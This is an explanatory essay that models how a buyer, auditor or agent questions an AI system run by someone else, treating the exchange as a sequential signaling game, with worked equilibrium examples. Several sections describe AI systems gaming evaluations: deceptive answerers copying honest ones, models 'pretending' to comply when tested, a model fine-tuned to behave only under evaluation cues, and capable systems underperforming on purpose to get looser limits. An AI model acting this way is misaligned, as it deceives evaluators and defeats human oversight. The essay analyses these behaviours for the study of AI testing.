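# Questioning an AI counterparty as a sequential signaling game

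## What game is played when someone questions an AI they do not control?

A signaling game is a model from economics and game theory in which one party knows something that matters to another and acts where the other can see it. The other then draws a conclusion and makes a decision. Economists built the model for job applicants and employers, but it also fits a newer situation, in which a buyer, an auditor or another AI agent questions an AI system that somebody else runs and must then accept or refuse a deal. The game is sequential because the questions come one after another, and each answer can shape the next question.

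Software agents already face this situation. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (Mittal, 2026) describes AI agents that delegate work to other agents they find in public registries. The caller can see the skill an agent lists and the responses it gives, but not the model behind them. In the paper's opening example, a planning agent has another agent summarize some contract clauses and gets back fluent legal prose that is wrong, with no sign that anything failed. Asking the other agent beforehand how good it was would have helped little, since every provider on an open network has a reason to describe itself favorably.

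Call the party that asks and finally decides the questioner, the AI system that replies the answerer, and the person or firm that runs the answerer its operator. A probe is any question or task that the questioner uses to learn about the answerer. The answerer comes in one of two types. An honest type has nothing to hide and answers truthfully. A deceptive type hides a fact that would make the questioner refuse, and it gains if the questioner accepts anyway. (The label describes what the answerer has to hide. A deceptive type may still, on occasion, admit the truth.)

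Suppose a buyer questions a seller's AI agent. Thirty percent of sellers have a sound offer, and their agents are the honest type; the other 70% have an offer with a hidden defect. The buyer gains 1 by accepting a sound offer, loses 1 by accepting an unsound one, and gets 0 by refusing. Either type of seller gains 1 from acceptance. If the buyer believes with probability p that the offer is sound, accepting is worth p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, so the buyer accepts if p is at least 0.5. If the buyer knows only that 30% of offers are sound, accepting is worth −0.4, so the buyer refuses every seller, including those with sound offers. A buyer who could identify every agent's type would accept only the sound offers and gain an average of 0.3 per seller, which is the most that questioning can be worth.

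### The order of moves

The game runs like this:

1. Nature draws the answerer's type, honest with probability 0.3 and deceptive with probability 0.7. The answerer observes the draw and the questioner does not.
2. The questioner picks a probe.
3. The answerer sees the probe and replies.
4. The questioner revises its belief about the type.
5. The questioner either goes back to step 2 with a new probe or stops, and accepts or refuses.

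"Nature" is a modeling device that John Harsanyi introduced in the late 1960s, as Slantchev (2008) recounts in *Game Theory*. It turns the questioner's ignorance about whom it faces into ignorance about an earlier move in the game, which game theorists already knew how to handle. But it requires both sides to start from the same 30% figure, and each to know that the other does.

Questioning differs from a secret inspection at step 3, because the answerer sees the probe before it replies. It can work out from the question what the questioner suspects and adapt its reply.

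The history at any point is the sequence of probes and answers so far, and both sides see all of it. A strategy for the questioner assigns each history either another probe or a final decision. A strategy for the answerer gives, for each type, an answer (or probabilities over answers) to every probe after every history. It must specify what the deceptive type would do even when the actual answerer is honest because, as Slantchev explains, the uninformed side (the questioner) has to reason about what each type would do, and the informed side (the answerer) has to anticipate that reasoning.

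### Beliefs and equilibrium

The questioner's belief is the probability it puts on the honest type after a given history. Write μ for the belief before an answer, H for the probability that the honest type gives that answer, and D for the probability that the deceptive type gives it. Bayes' rule then sets the new belief:

new belief = μH / (μH + (1 − μ)D)

Suppose the buyer asks whether the offer has any known defect. The honest type always answers "none", while the deceptive type answers "none" one time in five and otherwise admits the defect. Out of 100 sellers, all 30 honest ones answer "none", and so do 14 of the 70 deceptive ones. The belief after "none" is therefore 30/44, or about 0.68, and the buyer accepts. If the buyer asked another question before deciding, the next update would start from 0.68. Only the ratio of H to D moves the belief, so an answer that both types give equally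 often leaves it unchanged, however reassuring the wording.

The calculation depends on the "one time in five", which the buyer cannot observe. Equilibrium analysis derives each type's behavior from what would benefit that type. In a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, each side's strategy is the best it can do from every history onward, given its beliefs and the other side's strategy, and the beliefs follow from the strategies by Bayes' rule wherever that rule applies.

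*Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium*, a set of lecture notes from Ohio State University, gives the formal version for games in which everyone sees every action and only the types stay hidden. One of its conditions has the motto "You can't signal what you don't know." Here, that means the reply can change the questioner's belief about the answerer, but the questioner's own probe cannot, however cunning it is. The notes also cover answers that neither type gives in equilibrium. Bayes' rule would then divide by zero, so the questioner may form any new belief and continue updating from there. For example, if both types always answer "none", the questioner may treat a refusal to answer as a sign of deception, which gives the deceptive type a reason never to refuse.

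Requiring best replies even after histories that never occur rules out foolish plans for situations that are not supposed to arise. Weaker concepts allow such plans, as Battigalli (2025) points out in *Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium*. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Dynamic Games with Incomplete Information* gives an example in which a firm faces a worker who is probably the hard-working type, who prefers working to shirking. In one equilibrium of the weaker kind, the firm does not hire because it expects any worker to shirk, and planning to shirk does not lower the worker's payoff because the firm never hires. The stricter concept rules out this equilibrium because the hard-working type would work if hired.

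The same requirement applies to the questioner. A buyer may announce that it will walk away at the first evasive answer. But if its belief after that answer is still 0.6, walking away is not its best reply, so the answerer has no reason to take the threat seriously. It would be a different game if the buyer could commit to the rule beforehand.

### Separating, pooling and partial pooling

In a separating equilibrium the types behave differently, so the answers reveal the type. In a pooling equilibrium all types answer alike and the answers reveal nothing. Under partial pooling the deceptive type copies the honest one only some of the time. With the buyer's single question about defects, the arithmetic looks like this:

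| Deceptive type answers "none" | Belief after "none" | Buyer's decision after "none" | Buyer's average gain per seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never (separating) | 1 | Accept | 0.30 |
| One time in five | 0.68 | Accept | 0.16 |
| Three times in seven | 0.50 | Indifferent | 0 |
| Always (pooling) | 0.30 | Refuse | 0 |

These patterns of behavior are not yet equilibria. Whether a deceptive type would stick to any of them depends on how much it loses by copying another type. MIT OpenCourseWare works through a well-known toy game that shows how much that loss matters. A man orders breakfast while a bully watches and decides whether to pick a fight. Strong men like beer and weak men like quiche. To the man, the preferred breakfast is worth 1 and avoiding a fight is worth 2. The bully wants to fight only if the man is more likely weak than strong.

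If one man in ten is weak, there is a pooling equilibrium in which everyone orders beer, so the bully learns nothing and leaves them all alone. If tastes change so that a weak man would rather eat quiche and be beaten up than drink beer in peace, the types separate. With the original tastes but eight weak men in ten, weak men order beer a quarter of the time. Out of 100 men, 20 strong and 20 weak ones then drink beer, so the bully thinks a beer drinker is equally likely to be strong or weak, and he fights half of them. If weak men ordered beer more often, the bully would fight every beer drinker, and weak men would do better ordering quiche. If they ordered it less often, he would leave beer drinkers alone, and every weak man would switch to beer.

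That last version looks a lot like the buyer's problem, with its unfavorable odds and its threshold of one half. But the weak man gives up the quiche he prefers when he chooses beer, whereas in the buyer's problem as described so far, the deceptive seller loses nothing by answering "none".

### Signaling or screening?

The buyer who refuses everybody is stuck in what economists call a lemons market, where hidden low quality drives out good trades. The term comes from George Akerlof's analysis of used cars. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2001), in its background to that year's economics prize, describes two remedies, one initiated by the informed side and the other by the uninformed side.

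In *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973), the informed side acts. Some workers are worth 1 to an employer and others 2. An amount y of education costs the less productive worker y and the more productive one y/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least y* of education and 1 to everyone else. The less productive worker won't get y* of education if 2 − y* is less than 1, and the more productive one will if 2 − y*/2 is more than 1. Any y* between 1 and 2 therefore sorts the workers perfectly, even though education doesn't raise anyone's productivity in this example.

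In Rothschild and Stiglitz's *Equilibrium in Competitive Insurance Markets* (1976), the uninformed side sets the test. Insurers cannot tell careful customers from accident-prone ones, so they offer full cover at a high price and partial cover at a lower rate, and customers reveal their risk by what they buy. Low-risk customers end up with less insurance than they want, while high-risk customers are no better off than they would be without the low-risk ones. If there are few enough high-risk customers, the market may have no equilibrium. Anyone who designs tests for AI agents might consider that a test can work and still leave honest agents worse off.

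Stiglitz and Weiss (1990), in *Sorting Out the Differences Between Signaling and Screening Models*, distinguish the two by who moves first. In signaling the informed side does, and in screening the uninformed side does. Questioning has features of both. The questioner moves first in every round and can choose a probe that one type would find harder to answer than the other, as in screening. But an insurer that offers cheap partial cover has to honor it for whoever signs, whereas the questioner has promised nothing and will decide at the end according to what it then believes. So once the questioner has chosen a probe, the rest of the round is a signaling game, in which an informed answerer chooses a reply based on what the questioner will conclude from it.

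According to the textbook chapter *Signalling*, an agent is signaling if it chooses its signal before a contract is offered, and being screened if it chooses afterwards. An AI's answer comes after the question but before the questioner's decision, so it has elements of both. Such hybrids are not unusual (Slantchev mentions one about wartime negotiations). But the questioner is in a weaker position than the insurer, because it controls the questions but has not committed in advance to what follows from the answers.

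### Talk, costly signals and evidence

How much the answer "no known defect" can convey depends on what backs it. If nothing does, the answer is cheap talk, which *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) defines as the case where payoffs do not depend directly on the message. In the running example, the seller gains 1 from acceptance whatever its agent said.

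Suppose instead that the seller backs the answer with a bond and forfeits it if a defect turns up within the year. The bond is a costly signal. A seller whose goods are sound gives up the use of the money for a year, while a seller whose goods are defective expects to lose it. Spence calls it a critical assumption that the signal costs the better type less, because otherwise everyone facing the same rewards would invest in it in the same way. A bond that cost both sellers the same would therefore not distinguish them, however expensive it was.

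Evidence is information that the questioner holds or can get, and that can contradict a false answer, such as an inspection record. Mittal's examples for AI agents are a task whose answer the caller already knows, inserted before the real work, and a signed transcript of a public benchmark that anyone can rerun. Mittal concedes that some abilities are too expensive to test again, and in those cases the caller must again trust whoever signed the transcript. Spence also set apart what he called indices, observable traits that the applicant cannot alter. Like evidence, they do not change with what the applicant says.

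### What an AI answerer changes

Everything so far would also apply if the answerer were a human sales agent. When the answerer is an AI run by another party, the questioner's position changes in several ways, starting with what the questioner can see. In the supply-chain experiments of *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), each turn that a language model produces has a public part, with the offer and a short message, and a private part, with its reasoning and its stated belief about the other side's type. The other side sees only the public part. The operator may therefore have text that would help the questioner a great deal but that the questioner cannot see.

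The answerer also has the whole transcript. In the bargaining set-up of *Who Should Know What?* (2026), every call to an agent includes the complete public conversation and the agent's private information, so an agent answering the twentieth question can see the exact wording of the first nineteen and of its own replies. A human liar has to remember all that, and cross-examiners have long relied on lapses of memory.

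An outside questioner also cannot return to an earlier point in the conversation and try a different question, as whoever runs the model can. Each probe becomes part of the history that the answerer carries forward. Developers who test their own systems are better placed. In *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025) model an evaluator that tests one copy of an AI and then deploys a second copy, which cannot tell whether it is in a test or in the real world if the evaluator has designed the test well. The buyer could open a new conversation with the seller's agent, but the operator decides whether the agent keeps notes from the old one.

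A new conversation still usually reaches the same policy, however. One model with one set of instructions may be talking to thousands of buyers at once, so the answerer is more like a rule applied in many places than like a salesman. What one buyer learns about the rule could help the next. The operator can set the rule before any buyer arrives, and can also replace it. Mittal notes that a provider may swap the model behind an unchanged listing, in which case buyers' past experience was with an agent that no longer exists.

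Kovařík and colleagues argue that an AI need not literally "know" its type or "gain" from a sale for the analysis to apply, as long as it behaves as if it were reasoning strategically. Volkswagen's diesel cars, for example, ran software that detected an emissions test and switched to a cleaner mode, which can be analyzed as strategic behavior without assuming the cars had desires. The two-type model is harder to apply to the agent in Mittal's contract example, which is wrong about its own competence and faithfully reports its mistaken belief. Questions designed to catch a lie may miss this mistake because the agent isn't hiding anything.

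Language models don't necessarily play the equilibrium either. The standard result is that the informed side profits from what it knows. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) tested five models in bargaining where only one side was informed, and the uninformed side did better with all five. When only the seller was informed, the buyer came out ahead by 0.41 on a normalized scale for Claude Opus 4.7 and by 0.17 for Qwen3.5-9B. When only the buyer was informed, the seller came out ahead by 0.25 to 0.36. This large departure suggests treating the equilibrium as a standard for an agent whose operator has tuned it to sell, rather than as a forecast of what an off-the-shelf model will do.

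## When is questioning worthless?

In the running example, the buyer's questions are worthless because the deceptive seller loses nothing by answering "none". The proof assumes that the deceptive type can give every answer the honest type would give without losing anything by it, and that the buyer has no evidence that could contradict these answers. It also assumes that the deceptive type cares only about whether the buyer accepts.

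### The copying argument

Whatever method the questioner uses to choose its probes and reach its decision, it accepts an honest answerer with some probability h and a deceptive one with some probability d. The deceptive type can always answer as an honest answerer would after every history. The questioner then sees the same histories, with the same probabilities, as it would with an honest answerer, so it accepts with probability h. Since the deceptive type chooses whichever plan gives it the best chance of acceptance, d is at least h.

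If the buyer's prior belief is μ, its average payoff is therefore limited:

μh − (1 − μ)d ≤ μh − (1 − μ)h = (2μ − 1)h

When μ is below 0.5, the right-hand side is at most 0, which the buyer could get by refusing everyone. When μ is 0.5 or more, it is at most 2μ − 1, which the buyer could get by accepting everyone. So no method of questioning earns more than deciding on the prior belief alone. (If the buyer's gains and losses differ in size, the threshold moves away from 0.5 but the argument is the same.)

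When 30% of offers are sound, the buyer's average payoff is at most −0.4h. The buyer can avoid a negative average by refusing every offer, so h must be 0 in equilibrium. Then d must also be 0, because accepting only deceptive sellers would produce a loss. The buyer still refuses everyone, just as it would without asking anything. Each honest seller loses a deal that was worth 1 to each side, and the deceptive sellers also get nothing.

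The answers may still carry some information. Deceptive sellers get nothing whatever they say, so some may admit the defect. As long as no more than four in seven do, the buyer's belief after hearing "none" stays at 0.5 or below, and the buyer can go on refusing. In *Lecture 4* of an MIT course on game theory, Wolitzky (2024) says that every equilibrium is uninformative when there are two possible decisions and the sender always wants the same one. This is slightly too strong, because the answers can change the buyer's beliefs, but they can't give the buyer any information worth using. Wolitzky also notes that cheap talk always has a "babbling" equilibrium, in which the answers reveal nothing and the listener ignores them.

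### More questions, and rules fixed in advance

The proof holds for any number of probes. The first probe is the same for both types, because the questioner doesn't yet know which it faces. As long as the deceptive type copies the honest type's answers, each later probe is also the same, even if it depends on earlier answers. Asking a hundred questions in an order designed to expose contradictions doesn't help the buyer, because the deceptive agent gives the same replies as an honest agent, and those don't contradict one another. Choosing questions at random doesn't help either, since the agent sees each one before it replies. If questions cost money, the buyer would do better not to ask any.

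Committing to a decision rule beforehand doesn't help the buyer here, though commitment often helps the uninformed side because a rule can include decisions it would not want to carry out when the time came. The proof required the answerer to do what was best for it but did not require the questioner's decision to be a best reply, so it also covers a buyer who commits. Suppose the buyer commits to accepting any seller whose agent gets through twenty questions without a slip. If every honest agent passes, so does every deceptive one, and the buyer loses an average of 0.4 per seller.

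Promised rewards have a similar limit. Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, study a designer who commits to a scheme of rewards and prohibitions for an AI whose aims and abilities are unknown. They classify such schemes by what the designer can measure, and they label the case "Futile" when the designer can measure neither what the AI did nor the state of the world.

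Kovařík and colleagues make the same point about safety tests. In their model, a misaligned AI can comply, defect or "pretend", which means serving its own aims as far as it can without any risk of detection. An evaluator who can't tell pretending from complying can base a decision only on whether the AI defected. A misaligned AI then never complies, because pretending looks the same to the evaluator and serves the AI's aims better.

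*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) gives a statistical version of the copying argument. If two kinds of system produce the same distribution of observable behavior under a test, no decision rule based on that behavior can separate them. The paper assumes the distributions match, whereas the copying argument explains why an answerer with something to gain would make them match. This doesn't require an especially capable model. Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned a small one, Llama-3.2-3B, to comply when the prompt carried explicit signs of an evaluation and to behave differently when the same intent was only implicit. Such tests can still catch a system that misbehaves during the test, but they can't certify one that doesn't.

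### Where the proof can break down

Each assumption in the proof can fail, and questions may then become useful. The questioner may hold evidence that contradicts a copied answer, so a deceptive type that copies the honest type's answers is accepted less often than the honest type. Lies may bring penalties or be hard to construct, in which case the deceptive type may do best to avoid some of them even if it loses sales. The types may also differ in aims or knowledge. For example, a seller whose product never worked may not know what a working product's service records look like. Finally, the answerer may follow a fixed policy instead of choosing its best plan against this questioner.

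Economists have mostly studied the two ends of this range. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes one tradition in which agents can withhold information but not lie, and another in which they can lie at no direct cost. The copying argument belongs to the second tradition. Between these extremes, questions can help, but they may not, because even a signal that would separate the types perfectly can go unused.

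### Why pooling can survive where separation is possible

Suppose a seller can post a bond, which costs 0.2 if its offer is sound and an expected 1.2 if it is defective. In one equilibrium, sellers with sound offers post the bond and the buyer accepts whoever posts, leaving those sellers with 0.8 each. Sellers with defective offers don't post, because doing so would leave them with −0.2. The buyer then earns the full 0.3 per seller.

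In another equilibrium, no seller posts a bond, and the buyer refuses every seller and would refuse even one who did. Bayes' rule doesn't determine beliefs after actions that nobody takes, so the buyer may believe that a seller who posted a bond would be as likely as any other to have a defective product. At a belief of 0.3 the buyer would refuse, so a sound seller who posted a bond would pay 0.2 and still be refused.

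Real agents might get stuck in this equilibrium, where every seller strictly prefers not to post and the buyer strictly prefers to refuse. Sahitaj, Tsikiridis and Bichler (2026), in *On the Convergence of First-Order Methods in Signaling Games*, ran four standard learning algorithms on small signaling games and found that they reliably reached equilibria with strict preferences of this kind, including in games whose only equilibrium was a pooling one. In games with several pooling equilibria, three of the four algorithms reached different outcomes depending on where they started.

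In-Koo Cho and David Kreps proposed the intuitive criterion in 1987, and Wolitzky (2024) sets it out formally in *Lecture 3*. It restricts what the other side can believe after seeing an action that nobody takes in the equilibrium. If a type would get less from that action than it gets in the equilibrium, even with the most favorable reply that any belief could justify, the other side should put no probability on that type. The equilibrium fails the criterion if some type would then gain by taking the action.

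In the bond example, a seller with a defective product gets 0 in the pooling equilibrium and would get −0.2 from posting a bond, even if the buyer accepted. A seller with a sound product could get 0.8 from posting one. The buyer should therefore conclude that anyone who posts a bond has a sound product, and accept. Sellers with sound products then have a reason to post, so the pooling equilibrium fails.

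The criterion also rules out wasteful education. In Spence's example, any education requirement between 1 and 2 units sorted the two kinds of worker. But getting more than 1 unit would leave the less productive worker worse off even at the top wage, so employers should conclude that anyone with more than 1 is the more productive kind, and nobody needs to get more than slightly above 1. Wolitzky points out that this reasoning fails with three kinds of worker. A middling worker can count only on a middling wage, which may not justify getting enough education to deter the least productive worker even at the highest wage.

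Some pooling equilibria survive the intuitive criterion. In the breakfast game with one weak man in ten, there is an equilibrium in which everyone eats quiche because the bully would take a beer drinker for a weak man. The criterion rules this equilibrium out because a weak man who eats quiche and is left alone could not gain by switching to beer, so a beer drinker must be strong. The equilibrium in which everyone drinks beer survives, although the bully learns nothing from breakfast in either case.

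The criterion doesn't help a buyer who has only free answers to go on. Suppose every agent normally says "none", but one gives an elaborate reassurance instead. Either type could give that answer without loss and would gain if the buyer accepted, so the buyer has no grounds for excluding the deceptive type.

### More than two decisions

The buyer's problem is unusually hard because there are only two decisions and both types of seller want the same one. The standard model of cheap talk, from Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), allows more communication. Suppose an adviser knows the right size for an order, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The decision-maker wants to order exactly that amount, and the adviser wants 0.1 more. The adviser can't credibly report the exact figure, because if the decision-maker believed the report, the adviser would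 be tempted to add 0.1.

A vaguer report can be credible. In Wolitzky's worked example, the adviser reveals only whether the right size is above or below 0.3. The decision-maker orders 0.15 after "below" and 0.65 after "above", the midpoints of the two ranges. An adviser who knows that the right size is exactly 0.3 would like an order of 0.4, which is equally far from both. The adviser prefers the small order when the right size is below 0.3 and the large order when it is above, so reporting the true range is always best. Crawford and Sobel proved that in every equilibrium of their model the sender in effect reports only a range. As the bias grows, the possible reports get coarser, and in this example a bias of 0.25 or more leaves only babbling.

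Here even the number of rounds matters. Wolitzky describes a construction by Vijay Krishna and John Morgan in which the adviser first reveals whether the right size is above 0.2. If it is, the two sides hold a lottery that neither can rig. With probability 5/9, the adviser then also reveals whether the size is above 0.4; otherwise, the decision-maker orders 0.6. Because of that risk, advisers with low figures admit to them at the start. The decision-maker's average squared error falls slightly, from 0.0308 to 0.0300.

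In Crawford and Sobel's model, the adviser wants different orders in different circumstances, whereas a sales agent usually wants the sale regardless. Lipnowski and Ravid (2020), in *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives*, study senders like the sales agent, whose aims are known to the receiver and don't depend on the sender's private information. Such a sender must get the same payoff from every message it uses, since otherwise it would use only the better ones. When the only choice is yes or no, every message it uses must therefore have the same chance of getting a yes, and Lipnowski and Ravid confirm that neither side can then do better than with no information. With three possible decisions, two messages can give the sender the same payoff and still lead to different decisions.

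In their example, a think tank advises a lawmaker, who can pass reform 1, pass reform 2 or do nothing. One reform is good and the other is bad, and each is equally likely to be the good one. The think tank's payoff is 1 if reform 1 passes, 2 if reform 2 passes and 0 if neither does, regardless of which reform is good. The lawmaker will pass a reform only if the probability that it is good is at least 3/4, so without advice the lawmaker passes neither.

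Now suppose the think tank always recommends reform 2 when reform 2 is good, and also recommends it one time in three when reform 1 is good. A recommendation of reform 1 is then always right, so the lawmaker follows it. A recommendation of reform 2 is right with probability (1/2)/(1/2 + 1/6) = 3/4, which leaves the lawmaker indifferent, and we can suppose reform 2 then passes half the time. The think tank gets an average of 1 from either recommendation, so it has no reason to depart from the plan. Its recommendation of reform 2, the one it prefers, is credible because it is less reliable and so is followed less often. In Wolitzky's version of the example, a good reform is worth 1/3 to the lawmaker and a bad one −1, so the advice is worth an average of 1/9.

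Lipnowski and Ravid take a commercial example from Archishman Chakraborty and Rick Harbaugh that is closer to the case of the AI sales agent. A seller has two products, and the buyer also has an alternative to buying. The values of all three to the buyer are independent and equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If the seller gets the same from either sale, it can truthfully name the better product. Doing so raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3 and makes the buyer better off. A buyer may therefore learn something from asking an agent which of two products is better, even when asking whether either is any good would be pointless.

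It is unclear how far to rely on this. Wolitzky objects that these equilibria need a sender who is exactly indifferent between messages yet chooses among them according to facts it doesn't care about. If each agent had a slight private preference for selling one of the products, that preference would probably determine its recommendation.

### Limiting what the answerer can affect

A questioner who can't tell the types apart can still decide how much depends on the answers. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) analyzes this for medical treatment, with the same payoffs as the running example: 1 for treating a patient who needs it, −1 for treating one who doesn't, and 0 for not treating. An AI knows how patients' attributes relate to their need for treatment, and it is either aligned with the system's designer or trying to do harm. The designer chooses which attributes the AI may use,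 and the AI reports how need varies with them. Its report must agree with what the designer already knows, such as the overall share of patients who need treatment.

Suppose 30% of patients need treatment. Without the AI, the designer treats nobody and gets 0. Now suppose the designer lets the AI use an attribute that picks out 10% of patients. In the best case, all of them need treatment and the AI reports this, for a gain of 0.1. In the worst case, none of them do and the AI reports that they all do, for a loss of 0.1. The AI can't get the other 90% treated, because it would have to report that at least half of them need treatment. That would be at least 45% of all patients, and the designer knows the figure is 30%.

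Known proportions give less protection the closer they are to 50%. If 40% of patients need treatment and the attribute divides all patients into groups of 40% and 60%, a misaligned AI can report that two-thirds of the larger group need treatment when none do. The designer then treats that whole group and loses 0.6, while the most it could gain is 0.4. An attribute that picks out slightly less than 20% of patients prevents that lie and makes the possible loss equal to the possible gain again.

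None of this helps the buyer in the running example. When need is 30%, widening the AI's influence raises the best case and lowers the worst case by equal amounts, so a designer who thinks the AI is more likely to be misaligned than aligned should give it no information. Fudenberg and Liang also consider a designer who can choose attributes that may prove a patient needs treatment but can never rule it out, which makes the worst case milder. If 30% of patients need treatment and the chance of misalignment is 70%, the designer following their formula exposes about 1% of patients and gains roughly 0.0001 per patient. Likewise, a buyer who places a trial order a tenth of the usual size can lose at most 0.1 but still loses 0.04 on average. Smaller stakes suit a buyer who expects to gain but cannot afford the worst case.

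Another option is to restrict the kinds of task delegated to the AI. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) argues that delegating particular types of problem can be rational even when the AI is moderately misaligned, if its better knowledge or wider reach brings large enough gains. The paper also argues that delegating everything requires near-perfect alignment.

In a model by Bergemann and colleagues, testing an AI before setting its limits is worthless when more capable systems are also more biased. The AI is biased toward actions that are too high, so the designer caps what it may do. A capable system can underperform on a test, but a weak one can't overperform. Suppose a weak system can act up to 0.8 and has a bias of 0.1, while a strong one can act up to 1 and has a bias of 0.4. If the designer knew which was which, it would let the weak one do all it can and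 cap the strong one at 0.6. But if the caps depended on a test, the strong system would fail on purpose to get the looser one. The designer therefore does just as well with one cap for both (about 0.71 if the two systems are equally common). When bias falls with capability, testing works as well as knowing each system's type, because the systems that need the tighter cap are too weak to perform as well as the others.

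## When does the risk of being caught make answers informative?

The copying argument assumed that the buyer had no evidence to contradict a false answer. Suppose now that the buyer checks an inspection record after hearing the answer. If the offer has a hidden defect, the record shows it with probability d, and if the offer is sound, the record never shows one. From here on, d is the probability that evidence contradicts a lie, rather than the acceptance rate it stood for in the copying argument. If the agent answered "none" and the record shows a defect, the buyer refuses the offer and the seller loses an amount b, for example a deposit.

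A deceptive seller whose agent admits the defect gets 0. If the agent lies, the seller loses b with probability d. Otherwise the lie survives, and the buyer accepts with some probability a. Lying is therefore worth

(1 − d)a − db

When d is at least 1/(1 + b), a deceptive seller gains nothing by lying instead of admitting the defect, even if the buyer accepts every claim that survives (a = 1). If b equals the value of a sale, this threshold is a 50% chance of exposure. At or above the threshold, deceptive sellers admit their defects, so the types separate and the buyer earns the full 0.3 per seller.

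Below that threshold, the outcome depends largely on how good the record is by itself. If every deceptive seller lies, the buyer is left with 30 sound offers and 70(1 − d) unsound ones out of 100 sellers, and should accept them if d is at least 4/7, or about 0.57. So when d lies between 4/7 and 1/(1 + b), a range that exists only if b is below 0.75, every deceptive seller lies and the buyer accepts whatever the record doesn't contradict. The buyer profits from the record but would do just as well without asking anything.

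When d is below both thresholds, there is partial pooling. Take d = 0.3 and b = 1. If every deceptive seller lied, 49 unsound offers would survive alongside the 30 sound ones, the buyer would refuse them all, and a liar would be risking the penalty for nothing. If none lied, the buyer would accept every surviving claim, and a lie would be worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. In equilibrium, deceptive sellers lie with a probability q that leaves the buyer indifferent, and the buyer accepts at a rate that leaves them indifferent:

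0.3 = 0.7(1 − d)q, so q = 3/(7(1 − d)) ≈ 0.61

(1 − d)a = db, so a = db/(1 − d) ≈ 0.43

Out of 100 sellers, 30 are honest, about 43 lie and 27 admit the defect. The record exposes 13 of the liars, which leaves 30 sound offers and 30 unsound ones. The buyer accepts about 26 of these 60, half of them sound, and gains nothing. The honest sellers, who used to sell nothing, now earn an average of 0.43 each.

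Here is what happens with other penalties when d stays at 0.3:

| Penalty b | Deceptive sellers who lie | Surviving claims the buyer accepts | Buyer's gain per seller | Buyer's gain if it can commit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | At least 61% | None | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 61% | 21% | 0 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 61% | 43% | 0 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 61% | 86% | 0 | 0.26 |
| 2.5 | None | All | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Raising the penalty b from 0.5 to 2 doesn't reduce lying. Deceptive sellers lie at the rate that leaves the buyer indifferent between accepting and refusing, and that rate doesn't depend on b. A higher penalty lets the buyer accept more often without making lying profitable, so only honest sellers benefit until b exceeds 7/3, when lying stops. But any penalty rules out the equilibrium in which the buyer ignores the answers and refuses everybody. A deceptive seller who lied to that buyer would risk the penalty with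 no chance of being accepted, so any agent that still answered "none" would have to be honest, and the buyer would want to accept.

### What the buyer would gain by binding itself

The last column of the table assumes that the buyer can commit to an acceptance rate. With b = 1, suppose it commits to accepting three in seven surviving claims, the same rate as before. Deceptive sellers are still indifferent between lying and admitting. If they all admit, only sound offers remain, and the buyer earns 0.3 × 3/7, or about 0.13. Accepting 42% instead would give deceptive sellers a definite reason to admit and barely reduce the buyer's payoff. A rate above three in seven would be worse for the buyer, because deceptive sellers would again do better by lying, and for every 100 sellers each extra percentage point of acceptance would bring in 0.3 sound offers and 0.49 unsound ones.

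The plan fails if the buyer can't commit to it. Once deceptive sellers admit their defects, any seller who answers "none" and isn't caught in a lie must have a sound offer, so the buyer wants to accept every time. Deceptive sellers can foresee this, so they go back to lying. To keep its 0.13, the buyer has to turn away 57% of the sellers it knows to be sound.

One way around this is to let someone else decide. In *Good Cop, Bad Cop*, Ispano and Vida (2026) find that when a decision-maker delegates an interrogation, the ideal interrogator never has exactly the same preferences as the decision-maker and may be tougher or nicer. In the running example, the buyer wants someone tougher. Suppose the buyer hands the decision to an agent that accepts only when it is at least 90% sure the offer is sound. Deceptive sellers must then lie only about 7% of the time to leave that agent indifferent. The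 agent accepts three in seven surviving claims, and the buyer earns 0.11, most of what full commitment would bring. This works only if sellers know about the agent and the buyer does not overrule it.

### A suspect who knows how much evidence to expect

All deceptive sellers in the running example face the same risk of exposure, but real liars face different risks because some have been careful and others know they left traces. *Designing Interrogations* (Ispano and Vida, 2023) models this difference. A suspect's conduct is a number y between 0 and 1, which only he knows, and he is guilty if it falls below a known standard t. The investigator privately holds a piece of evidence z, which proves that y is less than z. A lower z is stronger evidence, and a z of t or less proves guilt. No evidence can prove innocence. The suspect doesn't know z, but the worse his conduct, the stronger the evidence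 he should expect.

One of the paper's illustrations is a telephonist suspected of leaving work early, where an unanswered call proves that he had already left. Suppose the possible times run from noon to midnight and his shift ends at 6 p.m. The paper's simplest case makes every combination of a departure and a later call equally likely, so three-quarters of suspects are guilty. The suspect says when he left. The investigator then clears him (worth 1 to him), charges him (0), or charges him and adds a penalty (−b, with b = 1 here). She wants to charge the guilty and clear the innocent, and in this example both mistakes are equally bad for her. She catches the suspect in a lie if he claims he was still at work when the call went unanswered.

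In the one-shot game the suspect makes his claim and the investigator decides. Ispano and Vida look at equilibria in which innocent suspects tell the truth. With these numbers, their formulas give the following:

- Anyone who left before 4 p.m. confesses.
- Anyone who left between 4 and 6 claims to have left two hours later than he did.
- The investigator clears anyone who claims 8 p.m. or later, unless the call contradicts him.
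- For a claim between 6 and 8, she clears him only if the call came late enough: after 10 p.m. for a claim of 6, after 9 for a claim of 7.

The investigator is more lenient when a telephonist claims to have left later, because a later claim is riskier for a liar. If she weren't, every liar would choose the earliest time that sounded innocent. For example, suppose a telephonist left at 5 but says he left at 7, and the call was equally likely to come at any time in the seven hours after 5. A call in the first two hours exposes him. If it came in the next two, the investigator charges him even though it doesn't expose him, and if it came in the last three, she clears him. His expected payoff is therefore 3/7 − 2/7 = 1/7. A telephonist who left at 3 would expect a loss from any lie, so he confesses.

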